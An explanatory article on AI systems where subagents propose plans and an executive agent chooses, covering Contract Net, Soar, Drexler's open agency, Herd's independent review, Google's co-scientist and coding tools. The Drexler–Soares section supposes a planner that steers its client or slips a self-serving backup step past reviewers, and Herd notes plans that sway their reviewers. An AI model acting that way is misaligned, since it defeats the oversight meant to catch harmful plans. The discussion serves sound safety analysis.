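# AI Agent Systems in Which Subagents Propose Options and an Executive Agent Chooses

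## What the architecture is and how one decision runs

In some AI systems, several subordinate programs each work out a plan for the same problem, and a supervising program then picks one, rejects them all, or asks for more information before deciding. Similarly, a homeowner might collect bids for a whole job from three builders and hire one or none of them. Tools for programmers can already run this way. Economists and decision theorists studied some of the questions this arrangement raises long before language models existed, such as whether the proposers' goals match the chooser's and how reliable the chooser's ranking is.

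### The parts

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that receives text and produces text in reply. A language-model agent adds software around the model so that it can do more than reply once. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (Pan, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that receives a task, tracks how far it has got, reads its tools' output, and decides whether to continue, ask for information, check its progress or stop. The tools are ordinary computer functions, such as opening a file or running a program. By this definition, a chatbot that answers one question and stops is the simplest case of an agent, with one model call and no tools.

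A subagent is an agent that works on a task for another agent. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, a subagent normally starts without seeing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it receives a message summarising the task and some standing material about the project, and it sends back a summary of its results. It doesn't send back the files and search results it went through, so the supervising agent has to choose between plans using only the subagents' accounts of them, unless it checks the work itself.

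The executive is the supervising agent. A proposer is a subagent that gives the executive options, which are candidate plans, actions or answers. The judge scores or ranks the options. In the simplest design the executive is also the judge; in others the judge is a second model or a mechanical procedure, such as a set of software tests. Executive, proposer and judge are roles, and one model can fill all three. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* makes the same point about its own scheme of proposers, critics and separate acting agents.

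### One decision, step by step

Suppose a company has to move its customer database from an old server to a new one while customers keep using the website. The executive sends the same brief to three subagents. It states the goal and the limits: lose no records, keep the site offline for at most ten minutes, and finish within a month. Each subagent must reply with a plan, the reasons for it, and any facts the plan depends on.

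Three plans come back.

- The first subagent proposes to shut the site on a Sunday night, copy everything across and restart on the new server. This is simple and easy to undo, but the copying takes about four hours.
- The second proposes to build a live copy on the new server, feed it every change as it happens, and switch over once the two match. The site goes offline for about five minutes. The plan depends on the old server's software being able to send out its changes as a stream.
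- The third proposes to rewrite the site's own code so that it saves each record in both databases, then to move the pages across one at a time. Customers would notice nothing, but the programming takes six weeks and the two copies may drift apart in the meantime.

The executive now scores the plans against the brief. The first breaks the ten-minute limit and the third breaks the deadline. The second meets the brief only if one fact about the old server is true, so the executive asks about that fact before choosing. If it is true, the executive chooses the second plan. Otherwise it rejects all three, and can then send out a revised brief or tell the company that no plan satisfies all the limits at once.

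In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
brief = goal + limits + form of reply

repeat until the budget runs out:
    options = one proposal from each subagent, given the brief
    scores  = the judge's score for each option
    best    = the option with the highest score

    if a missing fact could change the choice
       and finding it out costs less than it is worth:
        brief = brief + the answer          # ask, then repeat
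    else if score of best >= threshold:
        return best                         # choose
    else:
        brief = revised brief               # reject all, then repeat

return "no acceptable option"
```

The threshold lets the executive reject every plan. Without it, the loop would always return something, even if that were only the least bad of three bad plans. The line about missing facts is harder to carry out than it looks, because the executive has to estimate what an answer is worth before it has the answer. The executive can put the question to a tool, to the user or back to a subagent, and it may not need new proposals if the answer only changes the scores. In Claude Code, the main agent can send a follow-up message to most finished subagents, which then resume with their full history, but the built-in subagent for planning research cannot resume.

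Pan and colleagues wrote a similar loop in plain English, as instructions for a parent agent that leaves the substantive work to child agents. The parent must get five candidates unless the task specifies another number, and they must differ substantially in their core hypothesis, how they split up the problem, their evidence, their tools or how much risk they take. The parent first discards duplicates and any candidate that lacks support, looks too risky or is clearly worse than another. It compares the rest on fit to the task, quality of evidence, coherence and how much work they would take to repair. If none is good enough, it widens or redesigns the search. The published summary of the rules has no step for asking a question.

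The results were unimpressive. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults to fix, the rules raised the average number of agent runs per task from 1.1 to 5.7, while the share of faults fixed fell from 73.0% to 71.4%. On OSWorld, which consists of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, success rose from 44.4% to 47.2%, but agent runs rose only from 1.08 to 1.33 per task, so most tasks can hardly have had five separate proposers. The tests used only one small model, gpt-5.4-mini, and shifts of two or three points may be noise. The results are therefore weak evidence about the arrangement in general, though the fivefold increase in agent runs on SWE-bench Verified is a real drawback.

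### Dividing the work is a different arrangement

Much of what companies describe as subagents involves no choice between options. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls this pattern orchestrator-workers. A central model breaks a task into parts, hands the parts to other models and combines the results. The sample request in *Subagents*, OpenAI's documentation for its programming tool Codex, likewise asks for one agent for each of six aspects of a code change, including security, bugs and ease of maintenance, and then a summary of the findings on each. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the main agent solves a task by repeatedly delegating subtasks to subagents that it sets up as it goes. For systems in which a main agent uses subagents as tools, the paper lists three typical moves (acting directly, delegating a subtask and finishing), none of which is choosing between rival answers.

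If the database work were divided this way, one subagent would list the tables, another would write the copying program and a third would write the checks. The executive would join the pieces, and if the checks were poor, it would have no other set to choose. A simple way to tell the two arrangements apart is to remove one subagent's output. Divided work is then missing a part, whereas an executive with competing subagents still has complete plans to choose from, just one fewer.

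Anthropic's *A harness for every task* makes the same distinction. In its "tournament" pattern, several agents attempt the same task by different approaches, and a judging agent compares the results in pairs until one remains. For the three database plans, that takes two comparisons. Anthropic also recommends using scripts to coordinate many subagents for tasks such as a hard plan that deserves drafts from several independent angles. The underlying machinery is the same as for divided work, and it differs little between vendors. In *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, Willison found OpenAI's version very similar to Claude Code's. A single system can also divide a job into parts and then run a competition over the hardest part.

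### Branching

A subagent can also act as an executive with its own subagents. The second proposer in the database example might ask four subagents for different ways to build the live copy, choose one, and pass only that one up. Claude Code has a fixed limit of five levels of subagents below the main conversation. Codex allows one level by default, and OpenAI warns that deeper nesting can multiply the number of agents, increasing the cost and waiting time.

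The number of plans and decisions grows quickly with each level. In a three-level tree where every executive receives four options, the top executive has four subagents, each of those has four, and each of those has four again, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 final plans at the bottom. Selection then works upwards. Sixteen agents each choose among four plans, four agents each choose among four of the remaining plans, and the top executive chooses among the last four, which makes 16 + 4 + 1 = 21 selection decisions.

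The best of the 64 plans has to survive only the three decisions that lie on its own path to the top. If each selection keeps the best option with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the best plan comes through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. (The chance that all 21 decisions go right is only about 0.11, but 18 of them do not touch the best plan.)

| Levels | Final plans | Selection decisions | Chance that the best plan survives |
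|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 16 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 64 | 21 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 341 | 0.59 |

Whether 0.73 is good depends on the alternative. Picking at random from 64 plans would find the best one less than 2% of the time. A single executive that read all 64 would make one decision instead of three, but a much harder one. The 0.73 figure also assumes that the three decisions are independent, which is a simplification. If the same model judges at every level, it will probably pick the same plan again, and the best plan's chance of survival is then between 0.73 and 0.90. The same consistency works against a plan whose merits the model tends to miss. Losing the best plan may matter little, though, if the runner-up is nearly as good.

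### Terms for measuring the result

Best-of-n means drawing n outputs from one model for the same task and keeping the one with the highest score. It is the method most similar to an executive choosing among subagents' proposals, except that the options come from repeated runs of one model instead of separate subagents.

Majority voting picks the answer that occurs most often among the options. It needs no judge, but the answers must be able to match, so it suits a multiple-choice question far better than a choice among three differently worded migration plans.

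Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one option is correct or good enough. An executive that can only choose among the options, and cannot improve them, cannot succeed on a larger share of tasks than this.

The selection gap is coverage minus the share of tasks on which the executive chooses a correct option. If the subagents offer a workable plan in 80 migrations out of 100 and the executive picks a workable one in 65, the gap is 15 percentage points.

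A proxy score is the measurable number that the judge uses in place of an option's true value, which nobody knows at the time of choosing. For code, it might be the share of tests passed, but wrong answers can also pass a finite set of tests, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts*.

Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, can rise a lot while the reported answers improve much less. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had one model repeatedly try to fix a set of software faults. The share it fixed at least once rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. A system can use that increase if an automatic check can identify the working attempt. Brown and colleagues found that without such a check, majority voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

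### Three ways to fail

The system can fail because the subagents offer no good option or because the executive passes over a good one. The executive can also overrate the option it chooses, a tendency called the optimizer's curse.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, give a sense of how large the first two are. They put 2,450 medical questions to groups of five agents, three times. Majority voting got 41.06% right. Across that method and two others that let the agents share answers or evidence, coverage (the share of questions on which at least one agent produced the right answer) exceeded accuracy by 13.13 to 14.38 points. Adding that gap to the voting score puts coverage at roughly 55%, so on about 45% of the questions none of the five agents had produced the right answer. On these questions, at least, missing options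 caused more errors than bad choices did, whereas Bay and Yearick hold that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, not generating one.

Figures of this kind record only whether the chosen answer was right, so they don't show overrating. In the database move, overrating would show up if the second plan scored well because it was estimated to need five minutes offline, and then took forty. The plan might still have been the best of the three, but with an accurate estimate its score would have fallen below the executive's threshold. The executive would then have rejected all three plans and gone back to the company about the ten-minute limit.

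## Designs from 1980 to the present

Systems in which some components propose options and another chooses are decades older than language models, and two early designs handle the chooser's indecision more carefully than some recent products do. This section compares the designs by who proposes, who chooses, what the chooser sees, and what happens when it can't decide.

### Contract Net: bids for a task

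*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out rules that let computers on a network share work without a central controller. A computer that has a task to hand out becomes its manager. Other computers bid for the task, and the winner becomes the contractor. Neither role is permanent, since a contractor can become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the parts.

The manager first sends an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information each bid should include, and a deadline. Every computer that meets the conditions ranks the task against the other announcements it has received, and may bid once it is idle. The manager ranks the bids as they arrive and, if one is satisfactory, awards the contract without waiting for the rest.

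Smith's example is a network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a wide area. The managers have computing power but no sensors, so they announce the task of collecting signals, and each bid gives the bidder's position and a list of its sensors. Managers choose contractors that are spread across their area and have a good mix of sensor types. Bidders choose the nearest manager to avoid communication problems, so they wait to see which other managers are announcing before they bid. Smith counts this mutual selection as an advantage. Subagents in present-day coding tools normally cannot choose which agent they work for.

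A Contract Net bid describes the bidder's skills and equipment, not how it would do the job. In the database example, the manager would receive three such descriptions instead of three migration plans, and would learn how the winner planned to move the data only after awarding the contract. Each bidder also checks for itself whether it meets the conditions, and the protocol has no step to verify its report. This is reasonable when one team has programmed all the machines for one purpose, but much less so if the bidders have their own goals.

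In Smith's contract net protocol, if the deadline passes with no award, the manager can either choose the most acceptable bid or turn down every bid, wait, and announce the task again. Smith contrasted the option to wait with the usual practice of his time, which was to take the best machine available at that moment.

If no computer bids, the manager can request an immediate reply from each one stating whether it is busy, is ineligible, or ranked the task low. If all are busy, the manager waits and tries again. If all are ineligible, repeating the announcement would be pointless, so the manager may loosen the conditions. If they ranked the task low, the manager waits because their higher-ranked tasks may soon run out. It can also do the task itself. An executive that rejects three plans would benefit from the same kind of diagnosis, because a brief with an impossible deadline needs a different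 revision from one that left out a fact about the old server.

Smith demonstrated the scheme in a simulation and called his choices about the bidding process tentative. The paper is good evidence that the scheme can run but weaker evidence that it allocates work well.

### Soar: rules propose and a fixed procedure chooses

*SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) describes Soar, a program meant to provide the groundwork for general intelligence. Soar treats every task as a search for a way from the current state to a desired state, using operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. The paper's running example is the eight puzzle, a three-by-three tray with eight numbered tiles and one gap. Each operator slides a neighbouring tile into the gap.

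All of Soar's long-term knowledge consists of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, add this". In each cycle, Soar fires every rule whose conditions hold and continues until no rule can add anything more. Some rules propose operators. Others add preferences about them: that an operator is acceptable, should be rejected, is better or worse than another, or is the best or worst, or that the choice makes no difference.

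A fixed procedure then reads the preferences. It has no knowledge of the task, so it can't inspect an operator and form its own opinion, as a language model reading a plan can. It keeps each operator that some rule has marked acceptable and no rule has rejected. Next it removes those that another operator dominates, where

```
x dominates y  =  some preference ranks x above y,
                  and no preference ranks y above x
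```

If one operator remains, the procedure selects it. If several remain and the preferences mark them all as equally good, it picks one at random. (An operator already in place stays there unless something displaces it.) In any other case the procedure stops at an impasse, of which there are four kinds:

- a tie, where several operators remain and nothing ranks them
- a conflict, where the preferences contradict each other, for instance when one rule ranks left above down and another ranks down above left
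- no change, where the cycle leaves everything as it was, often because Soar has selected an operator but no rule specifies how to carry it out
- a rejection, where the rules have rejected the current choice and no acceptable alternative remains.

When Soar reaches an impasse, it automatically creates a new goal of finding the missing knowledge. Suppose three moves are possible in the eight puzzle (down, left and right) and no rule ranks them. Soar opens a subproblem in which it tries each move on a temporary copy of the board. One simple scoring rule gives a move 1 point if it brings a tile into its proper place, 0 if the tile is out of place both before and after, and −1 if the tile leaves its proper place. In the paper's example, down scores highest. Soar turns the scores into preferences, which break the tie, and continues the original search with that move. If the first trial had been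 enough to choose a move, Soar would have dropped the others.

If the subproblem fails to separate the options, a default rule declares tied operators equally good, and Soar chooses among them at random. If the operators conflict, the default is to reject them all, though the designers had little experience with conflicts and little trust in this default. When no viable operator is left, Soar rejects the earlier decision that led there, or halts if there is no earlier decision.

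When a subproblem produces a result, Soar also saves it as a new rule, through a mechanism called chunking, so that the same impasse doesn't arise in a similar situation later. This saves computation, because a subproblem can reach an impasse of its own and open another subproblem. Laird and colleagues wrote 52 default rules to limit this nesting, and warned that without them or other knowledge of the task, Soar could enter an endless series of nested impasses.

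An impasse is easy to detect, but it is an unreliable test for when to seek information. It arises when the rules give no preference or conflicting ones, so a wrong rule that clearly favours one option causes no impasse. Laird and colleagues acknowledged that one of their own rules for the eight puzzle, which favours moving a tile straight to its place, sometimes leads to a bad move. An executive could make the same mistake with the plan to build a live copy of the database. The plan might score so far above the others that the executive chooses it without seeking more information, even though the score depends on an unchecked fact about the old server.

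By 1987 Soar had handled a range of puzzles and part of one large industrial job, configuring computers, for which it had about a quarter of the functions of an existing program. Work on Soar has continued for decades, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists reinforcement learning and new forms of memory among the additions.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao et al., 2023) applied a similar search to language models. One model proposes several next steps, rates how promising each one is, and continues from the best few. In the game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, GPT-4 solved 4% of games when it reasoned in a single pass and 74% with the search. The result is now mostly of historical interest, because newer models do much of this trying and discarding within one long answer.

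### Drexler's services and open agencies

Unlike Smith and the designers of Soar, Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, was trying to guard against a dangerous proposer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that very capable AI could arrive as a collection of services, each performing tasks such as translation or engineering design. Developing new services would itself be one of the services. Much earlier writing on AI safety had imagined advanced AI as a single agent that holds its own goals, makes its own plans and carries them out.

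In Drexler's account, a planning service suggests options with their expected costs, benefits and risks, and a client decides. He saw that a service rewarded in training for good results can improve them by steering the client's decision. The service gains nothing by steering if training instead rewards it for predicting what would happen if the client picked each option. He also warned that market competition might still favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. A client who rewards whichever service sounds most convincing would again give services a reason to steer the decision.

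*The Open Agency Model* adapts the idea to language models. Drexler starts from the observation that such a model produces varied outputs on request and that people discard most of them. So discarding plans costs little, and no part of the system needs to be attached to a particular plan. The work runs as follows:

1. People state a goal in a prompt, along with limits such as a budget.
2. Several generative models produce different plans.
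3. Several other models, independent of one another, compare and criticise the plans.
4. People choose, with the help of those evaluations.
5. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a bounded task, a schedule and a budget.
6. Independent monitors report on the results, and the plan changes if they are poor.

Drexler thinks this design suits jobs such as building a factory or developing a drug, which require many skills over a long time. He sees no need for it in driving a car or playing a board game, where a single agent that decides quickly may be efficient and harmless. His everyday example is travel planning, where the system suggests itineraries and an agent's only action is to make the reservations.

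The chooser sees written plans, which must be clear enough for a different agent to carry out. This gives some protection against hidden intentions, and Drexler adds that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. He gives no rule for a deadlock among the critics. People make the decision and can ask for more plans. Because the steps are small, they can often correct a mistake before it becomes serious.

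Drexler has since developed the scheme under the name of role architectures, with more attention to the resources it requires. An extra critic may need only a different prompt and some computing time, with no new training. He also recommends giving models short, separate tasks instead of a continuous existence with a long memory. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends the comparison with human institutions, arguing that authority, delegation, accountability and review keep a large project on course without anyone having to control the participants' private thoughts.

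The comparison with institutions is attractive, but institutions also rely on no single employee being far more capable than all the reviewers together. Drexler offers no experiment to support these arguments about how to arrange AI systems.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Drexler's plan tries to avoid the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting a capable system to pursue what people intend. He argues that dividing the system into separate services doesn't remove the danger. Either the services all lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful and won't be able to do the jobs that matter, or one of them has it and contains the whole alignment problem.

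Drexler replies that he never assumed the parts must be weak. *The Open Agency Model* states that labour can be divided without dividing competence, and that a model of any ability could fill any role. The safety is supposed to come from what each role can do and from the checks between roles, and it depends partly on his claim that collusion among capable systems is fragile.

This answers the first half of the dilemma better than the second. If there is no limit on the planner's capability, the services won't be useless, but Soares can still ask what happens when the planner has a goal of its own. If the planner for the database move aimed to keep a copy of the records for itself, it could write a clear, well-argued plan in which one of forty steps creates a backup in the wrong place. Separating planning from action helps only if a critic or a person notices that step.

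The disagreement comes down to two questions. The first is whether a system can plan extremely well without acquiring aims of its own. This seems possible in principle, since a bank's security staff can work out how to rob the vault without wanting the money, but it is much less clear whether training reliably produces planners like that. The second is whether reviewers can recognise a harmful plan when its author is at least as capable as they are. They surely can for a travel itinerary, but Soares's worry is much more convincing for the design of a new drug, whose effects even an honest expert may be unable to foresee.

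In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that the arrangement mitigates the difficulty of controlling a generally intelligent agent but does not solve it. This seems right. An executive that can refuse a plan is better off than one that can't, but how well it uses that power depends on how well it understands the plan.

### Fresh reviewers for a single plan

Seth Herd, who also writes on AI safety, has proposed a smaller addition called internal independent review. It is for agents built around a language model that they prompt many times during a job. Before such an agent acts on a plan, its software starts new copies of the model to criticise the plan. These copies have not seen the discussion that led to the plan, so that discussion doesn't bias their criticism in the plan's favour.

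The software asks one copy how the plan could fail to reach the goal, and another what its worst side effect might be. Other copies estimate how likely each outcome is, and the software averages their answers. If an outcome is bad enough and likely enough, the agent revises the plan, makes a new one or asks a person. There may be only one plan, so the choice is whether to accept it or send it back, whereas Drexler's clients compare several.

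Herd expects developers to adopt this review willingly because it also catches plans that wouldn't work. He acknowledges that a plan can contain phrases that sway its reviewer, such as an assurance that the plan is very safe, and that copies of one model share its blind spots.

An example with invented figures shows how much the second weakness could matter. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of bad plans, and any of them can block a plan. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a bad plan with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%, and two of the three reviews are wasted. If each reviewer also wrongly blocks 5% of good plans, independently of the others, the three together block 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Herd expects developers to come under pressure to cut back a review that costs too much or blocks too many plans,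 and at 14% that pressure would be considerable.

He doesn't think the review is reliable enough to let an agent run unsupervised. He would combine it with safety instructions in the agent's goals and outside review of the agent's written reasoning.

### Google's AI co-scientist

*Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large working system in which proposals compete. A scientist gives the AI co-scientist a research goal in ordinary language, such as finding existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and it returns a ranked list of hypotheses with proposals for testing them. Google built the system on its Gemini 2.0 model, with different instructions for each role.

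A supervising agent turns the goal into a plan of work and divides computing time among the other agents. A generation agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses. A reflection agent reviews each hypothesis as a referee would, checking whether it is correct, new and testable. A ranking agent then runs a tournament among the hypotheses.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system by which chess players are ranked. Each new hypothesis starts at 1,200 points. The ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time, and the winner gains points while the loser drops. The gain is larger when the lower-rated one wins. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that A beats B is

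```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))
```

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. Hypotheses near the top get a longer comparison, in which the model simulates a scientific debate over several turns. Those lower down get a single quick judgement. Another agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, so that the tournament can set close rivals against each other.

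An evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the leading hypotheses to make new ones. These join the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision can't replace a good idea. A final agent looks for recurring criticisms in the reviews and debates and passes them to the other agents for the next round. The scientist can add ideas or comments along the way, and decides at the end which hypotheses are worth testing.

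This kind of rating measures how well a hypothesis does with the judge, which is the same underlying model that wrote the hypotheses. Google's researchers therefore checked the ratings against questions with known answers. On a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, higher-rated answers were more often right, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. That figure alone doesn't separate the tournament's contribution from that of the model and the extra computing. Research hypotheses are also harder to judge than multiple-choice answers.

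The team and its partners then ran laboratory tests. Specialists picked drug candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia from the system's suggestions, and some of these candidates inhibited leukaemia cells in vitro. Because the specialists' judgement contributed to this result, it shows that the list contained some good candidates but is much weaker evidence that the tournament ranked the best ideas highest. The tournament only ranks hypotheses, so it is left to the scientist to decide whether to reject them all.

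### Coding tools

Most of the large agent systems for programming divide the work among agents. Willison describes an experiment at Cursor, which makes a programming tool, in which hundreds of agents tried to build a web browser from scratch. Planning agents created tasks, working agents carried them out, and at the end of each cycle a judging agent decided whether the project was finished. The judge assessed a single browser and did not choose among competing versions.

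Over nearly a week, Cursor's agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a browser. Outsiders at first had reason to doubt the result, because the project's automatic checks were failing and it had no build instructions. After Cursor added instructions, Willison built the browser and found that it displayed real pages, with visible faults. Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, likewise splits a job among as many as 100 subagents. Moonshot claims that this cuts the running time by a factor of up to 4.5 compared with one agent, but this figure does not measure the quality of the result.

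Some systems also generate competing whole solutions, usually as an option the user can turn on. In 2025 OpenAI added an option to the online version of Codex that produces several answers to the same task for the user to choose from. Cursor 2.0, released in October 2025, could run up to eight agents on one request, each in its own copy of the code so that they didn't overwrite each other's files. Cursor reported that having several models try the same problem and keeping the best result improved the output, particularly on harder tasks, but gave no figures. A later update added an automatic judge that recommends one solution after all the agents finish and explains the choice.

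These choosers have an advantage over a client reading Drexler's plans because their options are finished work. A programmer or a judging model can run the tests on each version and see exactly what changed. For the database move, that would mean building all three migrations and trying them on a copy of the data. This would take far more work than comparing three descriptions, but it would show how long the site stays offline. Anthropic's tournament pattern is similar, except that it can make the choice without the user.

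The products mostly lack an equivalent of Soar's impasse. If two versions look equally good, or all eight are bad, the user has to notice and write a better request.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who proposes | Who chooses | What the chooser sees | When it can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract Net (1980) | Idle computers that meet the conditions | The manager of the task; bidders also choose which tasks to bid for | The bidder's capabilities, with no plan | Takes the best bid, waits and announces again, or asks why nobody bid |
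| Soar (1987) | Rules that match the current situation | A fixed procedure with no knowledge of the task | Preferences only | Opens a subproblem to find more knowledge; if a tie persists, picks at random |
| Tree of Thoughts (2023) | A language model | The same model's ratings, with a search program | Partial solutions | Keeps several and continues from each |
| Drexler's open agency | Several generative models | People, with the help of AI critics | Written plans and independent criticism | People can ask for more plans; no fixed rule for a deadlock |
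| Herd's internal review | The agent's planning steps | Software that combines the answers of fresh model copies | One plan and estimates of what could go wrong | Revises the plan or asks a person |
| AI co-scientist (2025) | Generation and evolution agents | A ranking agent, then the scientist | Hypotheses, reviews and simulated debates | Runs more comparisons; the scientist can reject the whole list |
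| Parallel attempts in Codex and Cursor (2025) | Several agents working on the same request | The user, in Cursor also with an automatic recommendation | Finished code that the user can test | The user decides or writes a new request |

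## Separate subagents compared with sampling one model many times

An executive can collect eight options from eight different subagents, or it can run one model eight times and choose among the outputs, which is called best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n is simpler, so separate subagents are worth using only if they solve tasks that repeated runs of one good model would miss, and if this gain outweighs any loss in the average quality of the options.

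### The coverage formula

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

```
coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

The formula is correct for a single task, but it can be badly wrong for a collection of tasks if p is their average success rate. Suppose the model has p = 0.5 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the other half, perhaps because those need a technique it hasn't learned. Its average success rate is 0.25, and for eight attempts the formula gives 1 − 0.75^8, or 0.90. But the model solves nearly every task in the first half at least once and none in the second, so its coverage is 0.50, and it would still be 0.50 after a hundred attempts.

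The correct method is to calculate coverage for each task separately and then average the results. This average can't exceed the formula's figure, because an increase in p adds less coverage when p is already high. The formula can greatly overestimate coverage. In Brown and colleagues' software experiment, a single attempt succeeded 15.9% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts 99% coverage after 27 attempts, but actual coverage was only 56% after 250.

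A second model helps if it can solve some of the tasks that the first can't. The table below uses the same invented tasks. The executive always gets eight options, either all from model A (p = 0.5 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest) or four from A and four from another model.

| Source of the eight options | Coverage | Average share of options that are right |
|---|---|---|
| All from A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
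| Half from a model with the same strengths as A | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Half from a model that is good where A fails, and fails where A is good | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Half from a weak model with p = 0.1 on every task | 0.65 | 0.175 |

The weak model raises coverage by 15 points, even though it is much worse than A on average, but it makes the executive's job harder. On the tasks that A can solve, the expected number of right options falls from 4 in 8 to 2.4 in 8. An executive that chose at random would be right 17.5% of the time instead of 25%.

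### Why different models repeat the same errors

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a mistake common in that text can turn up in all the models. In the database example, many online guides might wrongly claim that the old server's software can stream its changes. Three subagents from three companies could then all recommend the live copy, and the executive might take their agreement as confirmation.

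Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

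Sharing a developer or a base architecture raised agreement by about 7 or 8 percentage points on the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their developers and architectures differed. Using models from several developers therefore gives less variety than one might expect, particularly if the models are all accurate.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. The measure subtracts this:

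```
similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A similarity of 0 means that two models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracies would by chance. The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and the trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions.

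Neither team established the cause. Shared training data is a natural explanation, but they didn't test it by training models on different data. Both teams studied models from before mid-2025, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On such questions, every model may choose the same wrong answer, whereas a migration plan can go wrong in many more ways.

Shared wrong answers do the most damage to majority voting, because they collect the votes. Coverage depends only on how often all the proposers fail on the same task, whether or not their wrong answers match. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring coverage. Up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, an applicant would have missed all 20 interviews with probability 0.75^20, or 0.3%.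 In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them were presumably poor candidates whom every employer should reject, so the 20% isn't an error rate. Still, the 20 different models clearly didn't give applicants 20 independent chances.

Statisticians describe this loss as a reduction in the effective number of options. If each pair among n options has correlation ρ, then

```
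effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

With no correlation this equals n, and with perfect correlation it equals 1. However many options the executive collects, the effective number stays below 1/ρ. The formula is exact for the precision of an average of several scores and only a rough guide to coverage, but it works surprisingly well for model A. The correlation between two of A's attempts at the same task is the variance of p across tasks, 0.0625, divided by 0.25 × 0.75, which gives 1/3. Eight attempts then count as 2.4 independent ones, and 1 − 0.75^2.4 is 0.50, the true coverage. (The close match is partly luck. For 100 attempts the same method gives 0.57.)

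### Mixing models or repeating the best one

The most obvious way to get different options is to use different models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early case for this. In its design, several models answer a request, and models in the next layer read all those answers before writing their own. A mix of openly available models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a GPT-4 judge compares answers with reference answers, while GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%. But the mix made many model calls per request and GPT-4 Omni made one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from using different models or from making more calls.

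*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from six different models with six samples from the best of those models, using the same model to merge the answers in both cases. Sampling the best model raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 59.1 to 65.7. The six models' individual scores ranged from 25.4 to 53.1, so the mix had included many weak answers.

They also tested a case that should favour mixing, with one specialist model each for general knowledge, code and mathematics. In each subject, six samples from the right specialist beat the best of 13 mixes, by 0.1 points in general knowledge, 3.8 in code and 0.8 in mathematics. Choosing the right specialist requires knowing which one suits the question. When the test covered all three subjects with one fixed set of proposers, the two best mixes averaged 59.9 and 60.0, against 59.7 for six samples from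 the best all-rounder. Sending each question to its specialist would have scored 62.7.

Mixing models therefore reduces the risk of choosing the wrong one, but the benefit seems modest. This fits a test by Li and colleagues of two models with almost identical scores on general knowledge, 66.2 and 66.4. Merging three samples from each produced a score of 70.7, while merging six samples from a single model produced 69.0 for one and 71.3 for the other. The models' individual scores were too close to predict this difference.

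Across more than 70 combinations, results improved with both the average quality of the proposers and the variety of their answers. A typical increase in quality improved results 1.4 to 3.2 times as much as a typical increase in variety, depending on the subject.

These experiments used models that are small by present standards, and the final model merged the answers instead of choosing one. Weak proposers might do less harm when an executive picks a single option, because it can ignore five bad ones if it can recognise them. But the option it picks can only be as good as the best of the six, whereas merging can produce a better answer.

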